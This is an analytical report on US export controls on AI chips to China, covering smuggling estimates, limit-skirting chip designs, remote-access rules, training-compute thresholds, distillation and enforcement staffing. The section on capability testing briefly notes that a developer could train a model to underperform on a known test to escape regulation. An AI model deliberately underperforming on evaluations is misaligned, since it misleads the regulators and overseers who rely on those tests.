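Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In October 2023 they had forecast only a 50 per cent chance that the 2024 total would exceed 12,500. Their model includes smuggling by small dealers and a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and divert at least 40 per cent of them. They gave the second route only about a 20 per cent chance of being in use in 2024. The chips that Bloomberg later reported missing from Megaspeed's data centres would fit this route if they went to China.

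ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adopts the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. In H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals, the estimates compare as follows:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
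| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows use the same estimate for 2024 but give different figures because ChinaTalk counted every chip as a full H100. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, each worth roughly a third of an H100. If ChinaTalk had converted the A100s to H100 equivalents, its two-year total would be about 415,000. The figures for 2025 differ mostly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were B200s or similar.

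These estimates agree partly because they share sources. Epoch AI adapted its dealer model from the CNAS one, and all three groups used many of the same news stories. A single event can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro indictment, and adding that case raised it by 30 per cent.

### Servers missing from Malaysia's exports

Trade records can reveal signs of smuggling without an assumption about what share of it is detected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because the company shipping servers out of Malaysia has a reason to hide what they are and the importer in China does not.

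There are other possible explanations. Customs agencies generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, and exports by their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a trader in Singapore, who resells it to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia assembles servers on a large scale. TrendForce (2025) reported that Super Micro's plant in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could make up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn had been assembling racks there since 2023. Many servers contain no restricted chips and can legally go to China. The two countries may also differ in how they classify the same machine or treat goods passing through free-trade zones. Import values, unlike export values, often include freight and insurance,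 but these usually add only a few per cent.

If the Singapore explanation is right, the missing servers should appear in Malaysia's exports to other places, which can be checked. Until someone accounts for them, the gap is suggestive. Even if the whole $3.2 billion was restricted chips, it would amount to about 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the known cases. The total could still be 300,000 or a million, because other routes exist and smugglers can misdescribe goods in both countries.

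It is still more than 200 times the $13.4 million of shipments that C4ADS found by searching trade records for named chips. Malaysia's legitimate demand is also large. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. The rise could reflect a data-centre boom, smuggling or both.

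### Smuggled chips as a share of China's compute

ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute by adding up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
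| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of a world stock of roughly 20 million. Smuggled chips make up a quarter of the compute inside China. Their share rises to about a third with the higher estimate of 660,000, and to above half at the top of Epoch AI's interval. But 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's compute, roughly what the American company xAI had at the end of 2025.

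A separate article for ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article derived a minimum of 558,000 and then assumed that Chinese companies use only 20 per cent of their total capacity. Assuming 40 per cent instead would give 1.4 million.

### How far behind Chinese models are

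The best Chinese models are some months behind American ones. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months since 2023 on a combined index of benchmarks, ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third on an independent index, behind two American models.

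Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that the top US and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart. That gap is consistent with a lag of several months, because a few points on a benchmark may take months of work to gain.

### The case that the controls work

Supporters of the controls can point out that the United States has much more compute than China. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and about ten days of that output would equal the median estimate of all compute smuggled through the end of 2025. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the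 largest American one.

Chinese factories cannot soon make up the difference. Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Smuggling also eases this shortage, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still projects that its output will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

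Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number of legal ones. They often arrive in small batches, and Nvidia doesn't repair them, which makes it harder to build the large clusters that training needs. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The models it released the following winter ran on H800s that Nvidia had sold to China legally before October 2023, though many commentators took them as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist argued in June 2025 that effective restrictions were too recent to show their full effect.

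### The case that leakage and Chinese production defeat them

That last argument has weakened with time. More than three years after BIS banned the H800, Chinese companies are still releasing models within months of the frontier. If the restrictions had a growing effect as older chips wore out, the lag should have widened, but the measurements show little sign of that.

Smuggled computing power matters more than its share of the world total suggests, because smugglers bring in the best chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that in 2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China. They also found that dealers typically charged about 1.3 times the normal price and delivered within weeks. Buyers would pay far more if the controls had made these chips really scarce, although the lack of a warranty and repairs also keeps the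 price down. The total amount smuggled hardly matters for military users. The Chinese institutions in the C4ADS procurement records, most with ties to the defence industry, needed only 56 chips between them.

The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that over 90 per cent of the Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, by rated performance. Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026,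 according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip factory, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. This is consistent with the low forecasts for finished chips, because the dies are of little use without high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. The shortage should ease, however. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028.

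### What the evidence supports on each point

There is much better evidence that the controls limit China's compute than that they hold back its best models. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, a country with a seventh of the American total is about two years behind in compute, but the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind. Companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and a developer that follows others can reuse published methods. A shortage may therefore first limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

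The same growth rate can be used to estimate roughly how much better enforcement would achieve. If smuggled chips are a third of the compute inside China, losing them would set that stock back by about five months, or about three months if the stock includes chips rented abroad. The effect on China's best models would probably be smaller.

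## Lawful ways round the limits

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more than twice as much computing power from chips they rent abroad as from smuggled chips. They have also bought large numbers of chips that American firms designed to stay just inside the US limits. Most of this trade was legal, or the companies involved had good reason to think it was.

Any numerical limit encourages lawful avoidance, because a tiny change in a product can greatly change how the law treats it. French firms used to take on many extra duties when they reached 50 employees, and unusually many firms had 49. Regulators also have to limit something they can measure, such as operations per second, although they care about what a buyer can do with the chip. A designer can reduce the measured quantity just enough to comply and improve something the limit doesn't cover. Regulators can't solve this by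 keeping the number secret, because companies have to know what they may sell.

### Chips built to the limit

Under the October 2022 rule, BIS controlled a chip only if it had both processing power of at least 4,800, on roughly the scale now called TPP, and a total connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS aimed the second condition at large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave them idle.

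Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections. In 2023 it did the same with the H100 to create the H800. Both new chips kept the processing power of the originals.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Not controlled | Controlled |
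| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The slower links were a modest handicap. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days, although the restriction was meant to make such training impractical. To work around it, the company's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage communication.

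The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of the modified chips, about 100,000 A800s, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. BIS closed the gap that October by removing the condition on connection speed. The revised rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), so the chips due in 2024 would have needed licences. The firm added that the press expected further updates at least once a year. At that pace, a company with a compliant design can sell it for a year before the rule changes to cover it, which is about as long as Nvidia sold the A800.

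The next design, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the October 2023 rule's lower tier of control began for most data-centre chips. That is 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so the H20 is poor for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and a chip generating an answer must read much of the model from memory for every word or part of a word, so memory speed often determines how fast a model can serve its users. According to SemiAnalysis, by early 2025 Nvidia, AMD and Intel had legally shipped more than a million chips made for China that skirted the limits.

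In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip with the same memory or connection speeds. A letter is faster than a new rule and gives chip designers less to design around. The rule of January 2026 then made memory bandwidth a formal criterion. Pillsbury, another law firm, says that case-by-case review covers chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD rates the MI325X at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 20,900. That is just under the limit of 21,000, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit the chip.

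Measuring more properties makes the designer's job harder, because a chip that has to be slow at arithmetic, memory access and communication is of little use. But regulators added each of these limits after the need for it became clear from a product already made.

### Renting chips abroad

Limits on possession don't affect a company that rents chips over a network. BIS advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data-centre operators could therefore rent controlled chips to Chinese customers who could not have bought them.

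*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives examples of Chinese organisations turning to foreign data centres and cloud services. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and at least eleven entities linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries. Many Chinese customers sign contracts for five to seven years.

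ChinaTalk estimated that all such rentals came to about 1 million H100-equivalents. Unlike smuggled chips, rented chips are usually in large clusters that the manufacturer will repair, but they are less suitable for some military purposes. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions still require chips on site.

Some Chinese companies went further and bought chips for subsidiaries abroad. These purchases had needed a licence since October 2023, but Morrison Foerster notes that after the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether some provisions restating older guidance still applied. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that such subsidiaries need licences. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said subsidiaries had very likely bought Blackwell chips in large numbers (investingLive, 2026), and a Tom's Hardware headline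 mentions a report of hundreds of thousands of chips. The guidance did not require data centres to stop running or servicing the chips they already had.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will give large amounts of compute to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries, including firms whose ultimate parent is there. Officials review applications case by case. The rule therefore restricts renting without declaring cloud computing an export.

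The licence requirement can also apply after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later begins to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese company, the change of use needs a licence even if the chips never move. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. Chips built into a foreign-made machine are still covered, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

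Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat works best on operators that need more American chips to expand, and those content with the machines they have may ignore it.

The rule's second part is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, a list to which the Commerce Secretary can add. There are several exceptions:

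- Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent need no licence for the five countries, provided that somebody files monthly reports on the shipments, as described by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
- Compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, does not need a remote-access licence, though it does have to be reported.
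- Some shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

American companies are exempt only from the licence for the five countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a remote-access licence to serve large Chinese customers from there.

Another part concerns chip factories. Since the Sophgo affair, powerful chips from unapproved designers have been presumed to be controlled. Designers from countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

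### What the threshold allows

The remote-access requirement begins above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. It takes only about 300 B200s to reach the same total, if each counts as 2.5 H100s. The known arrangements are well above the threshold:

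| Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 (2,048 H800s, in China) | 2,048 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech in Indonesia (2,300 Blackwell chips) | 5,750 | 8 |
| Tencent in Japan (15,000 B200s) | 37,500 | 49 |
| All chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1,026,000 | 1,350 |

Tan argues that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is true of the largest models of 2026, but INF Tech's chips have almost three times the rated power of the cluster that trained V3, which was close to the frontier two years ago. Even 760 H100s could have trained V3 in about five months. The threshold is low enough to cover the big contracts, but a customer below it can still train a fairly capable model by taking longer.

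The obvious way to stay below such a threshold is to divide the chips among several buildings. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The limit is new, but the firm already suggests that companies with several sites consider arranging their business around it by separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

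Aggregation works reasonably well for a single operator, because it knows its own network. It is harder if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies, which may not know about one another. Training a model across these sites would be slower, because the customer would have to coordinate the work over ordinary long-distance connections. Serving a finished model is easy to divide, since each site can run its own copy. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate arrangements of this kind to replace everything they rent abroad, so splitting is more useful to small customers than to large ones like Tencent.

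### Objections to the rule

BIS has published little evidence about the size of the problem, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that it did not say how much compute restricted customers obtain remotely. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five, and asks whether better enforcement of existing rules would have achieved as much. Court cases provide some evidence for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where smugglers have allegedly used false customers or destinations. The case for including Indonesia rests more on lawful renting, and the prosecutions so far offer no comparable evidence about Brazil.

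The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS issued it without prior notice or public comment, as Johnson reports, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force. BIS, which has to interpret the rule and review the licences, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule's statements about past rentals are also awkward because operators relied on opinions that BIS had published in 2009 and 2014.

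A more serious weakness is that the rule applies only to data centres overseas. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company is a subsidiary of a foreign one, so BIS has limited power to control who uses those chips remotely. Six months before the rule, Tan warned that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. They may have avoided this because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) also calls the lack of oversight of cloud use relevant to national security a glaring gap. To close it, the proposed Remote Access Security Act would define remote access as a form of export, letting BIS regulate cloud services wherever the chips are. The House of Representatives has passed two versions. The first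 stalled in the Senate, and the second had not become law when Tan wrote in May.

The list of five countries omits India, one of the transit countries in the trade records that C4ADS examined. It also omits Japan, where Tencent rents its chips and where, according to prosecutors, a company ordered servers that were really for Megaspeed. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. The exception for American companies is also risky, because several of the smuggling cases involved front companies in the United States. The monthly reports will help only if somebody checks whether the companies named in them are fronts.

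Tan also gives reasons not to control cloud access at all. Foreign operators might choose Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, though Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. American intelligence agencies can legally obtain information about foreign customers from US cloud providers, and would lose that access for any business that moved elsewhere. The United States can also cut off cloud access only once, and doing so may be more useful as a threat. Supporters of controls argue that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip but permit its remote use. They expect the restrictions to slow Chinese developers and make licences for physical chips more valuable in negotiations.

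China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, without naming any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The threat is credible because China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, when the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year.

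### Identifying the customer

The scheme depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers are. The November rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The January 2026 rule already required buyers in China to screen the people who use their chips remotely. American cloud companies have no comparable general duty for AI customers. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that they verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model, but it had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later.

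An operator has to find out who signed the contract, who owns that company, how much compute it uses in total and, because of the exception for recommender systems, what it uses the compute for. Each of these checks can fail. Tan mentions shell companies that hide the owners, virtual private networks that hide a user's location, and customers who split training across several clusters so that no provider sees all of it.

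Ownership is probably the hardest to establish, as Nvidia's review of Megaspeed showed. A cloud provider reviewing a tenant who wants a few hundred chips will know less than Nvidia did. Payment records could help, since the money in the Florida and Texas smuggling cases came from China.

The use of the chips is also difficult to check. Providers generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they have the technical means. A company like ByteDance needs recommender systems and also trains language models, and both can run on the same machines. The exception is strict in requiring that the chips be used "exclusively" for the permitted purpose, but an operator that doesn't look at the workload has to rely on the customer's assurance.

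Tan proposes strict identification for anyone connected with the Entity List, and an audit when a renter passes a certain amount of compute. This would spare the many small customers who rent chips for ordinary business, but it would not catch customers who divide a large order among providers. To catch them, providers would have to report large customers to a common body that could add up the totals, much as banks report large cash payments. That body would also need to recognise when companies with different names belong to the same owner.

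### Thresholds for training

Some laws leave the chips alone and set a limit on the training of the model. The two usual figures are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate the number quite simply: it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that are active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

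6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A developer whose model exceeds this must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the model is presumed to pose systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold at 10^26. Developers above it must publish information about the model and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, as did the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated it as the frontier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus lower, at about 10^25.

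Both the European and the Californian laws count computing beyond the first long training run. The EU total includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, if their purpose is to improve the model before release. The Californian total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, even if the developer began with somebody else's model.

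### Better algorithms

V3 was among the best models in the world when DeepSeek released it, and by the calculation above it used a third of the European threshold. As training methods improve, developers can more easily stay below a threshold set as a fixed number of operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 after a little over two years. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold without planning to avoid the law, either by waiting or by training more efficiently.

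As hardware gets cheaper, more models exceed the compute thresholds. A threshold that singled out a handful of developers in 2023 can cover many unremarkable models a few years later. Legislators expected the thresholds to become outdated, so the Commission can change the European one without a new act of parliament, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

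It is less obvious whether the thresholds should rise or fall. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, its threshold should rise as the frontier does. But a law meant to cover every model with some dangerous ability needs a threshold that falls each year, because reproducing the ability takes less and less compute. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. A falling threshold would also eventually apply to universities and small companies, most of which train models that nobody worries about.

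### Training in several places or stages

A developer that trains a model at four sites must still add up the operations at all four, but dispersal makes the legal total harder for others to check. A single very large data centre is visible from its electricity use, and its operator knows roughly how much computing a customer bought. If four operators run the sites, each knows of only about a quarter of the computing. The aggregation rule for linked data centres and the pooling of reports from cloud providers would both help, for the same reasons as with remote access.

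Training in stages causes a different problem when more than one company is involved. One developer may publish a model whose training stayed below the threshold, another may add reinforcement learning, and a third may adapt the result to a particular task. If the law counts only each company's own compute, none of them may reach the limit. Californian law deals with this by including the compute used to train the model that the developer started from. In the EU, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies an existing model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This spares thousands of small firms from being responsible for a model they have barely changed. But a company could add a good deal of capability with less than a third, particularly through reinforcement learning, which can improve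 a model's reasoning considerably with a fraction of the compute used in the first stage.

A model can also do better on a hard problem by computing for longer before it answers. This computation happens after training, so thresholds on training compute do not cover it.

### Learning from other models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the new model learns from finished answers and explanations, its developer can reach a given standard with much less compute than the stronger model's developer needed. Companies commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. No law forbids the technique itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

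On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). In July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

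Both accounts fit the fact that China is much further behind in compute than in model quality. They are difficult to tell apart from outside because better algorithms and rented chips would have much the same effect. Engineering seems to deserve a good part of the credit, because DeepSeek described V3's methods in detail and other developers have adopted some of them. Officials who want tighter controls also have a reason to prefer an explanation in which Chinese progress depends on American models.

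Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers does little to fix a training threshold. A model with 500 billion active parameters needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, so ten billion tokens of training material would take 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the European threshold. Nearly all the computing that makes those answers valuable went into training the teacher. Adding the teacher's whole training to the student's total would affect almost every new model, because almost all of them have learned from some of the AI-written text now widespread on the internet.

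The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a narrower approach. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, which left out casual use of AI-written text. A regulator would still have to prove where the training data came from, which is difficult if the developer is abroad and denies the distillation. The companies that own the teacher models are better placed to act, since they can see when an account sends millions of systematic questions. But like cloud providers, they need to know who their customers are, because a customer can spread its requests over many accounts and hide behind intermediaries.

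### Testing capability instead

If the number of training operations is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, regulators could measure capability directly. The AI Act already partly allows this, since the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as one with systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of business users. A capability test would have identified a model like V3 whether its strength came from good engineering, distillation or an enormous cluster.

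A capability test can be run only once there is a model to test, while a developer can calculate operations before training starts. Tests also become outdated as models solve them. A developer who wants to avoid regulation can train a model to do badly on a known test, or simply not draw out its best performance, and neither would lower the count of operations. A regulator would need access to the model and the skill to look for abilities that the developer has not disclosed.

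Compute therefore makes more sense as a first filter. A law could require developers above a fairly low compute threshold to test their models and report the results, and could impose heavier duties depending on those results. Developers of harmless models would then have only one modest obligation, and the exact threshold would matter less. This works only for laws about models. Chip sellers and cloud providers have to decide whether to serve a customer before the model exists, so they can judge only by the amount of compute and the customer's identity.

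## Why enforcement falls short

Export violations get past BIS partly because it is short of staff. Its enforcement unit has 299 positions to enforce American controls on products ranging from car software to chipmaking machines, while a single buyer of AI servers, Company-1 in the Super Micro case, spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Sellers also have little legal duty to find out where their goods end up, smuggling can be profitable despite the risk of punishment, and much of the trade happens where American officials have no authority. The US government has also sometimes chosen not to use its powers.

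### Staff and money

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee in July that enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The administration asked Congress to nearly double the agency's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, total | $235 million | $450 million |
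| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officers abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress has not yet granted the increase. The House committee's bill would provide the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*), and the Senate committee's bill would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding rate, so BIS may be halfway through the fiscal year before it can start hiring.

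The officers abroad carry out post-shipment verifications, the inspections for which the alleged Super Micro conspirators prepared their replicas. Specialists in the United States choose the targets from shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2026). If each of the 25 officers completed two checks a week, they would manage about 2,500 a year for all the goods that BIS controls. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would fill more than a million eight-chip servers if every chip were a B200. Most of those will stay in the United States, and one visit can cover thousands of machines, but the officers can still inspect only a small share of the sites. Even fewer officers were abroad when the largest known schemes were under way. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number at 12 in June 2025.

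An inspector also needs to know how many machines a site should have. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the government's records add up what sellers have shipped over time but don't show what a site should hold today. The ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres in a pre-approval programme have to keep them and report twice a year.

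More money has not always made BIS better prepared. Its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. BIS used the most recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new communications technology office. GAO also found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) called BIS "chronically understaffed" and said it was going through significant turnover.

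Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. The figures so far support this. The enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. In 2026 the settlement with Applied Materials alone was twice the unit's annual budget. But the biggest recent fines came from established companies with money and an American business to protect. An agency that judged its agents by the fines they collected would have more reason to pursue such companies and less reason to spend two years on a smuggler with an empty office and no assets.

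### What a seller has to know

BIS can fine a company for its own unlicensed shipment even if the company did not know about the rule. Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes two examples from early 2026. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian maker of brushes used in chip production, had no export compliance policy and did not know that it needed a licence to supply SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker. The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, did not realise that US rules applied to goods transferred within China. The penalty in each case was about $1.5 million.

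The law is more lenient on a seller when someone else diverts the goods later. Nvidia or a server maker is then liable only if it had "knowledge" that the buyer intended to divert them. Export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it if a seller consciously disregarded the facts or avoided learning them. BIS also publishes a list of red flags, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, and a seller who sees one must make inquiries. Avellar and Grunewald add that a company may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from saying how they will use the goods.

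This standard is fairly demanding on paper, but the seller's duty to inquire begins only when it notices a warning sign. In a long chain of sales, a small reseller near the end may know where the machines are going, while the server maker sees an ordinary order from a distributor it has dealt with for years. No general rule requires the server maker to ask who the next buyer is. As a result, the companies that could pay a large penalty tend not to know where the machines are going, and those that do know are often small, foreign and easy to dissolve.

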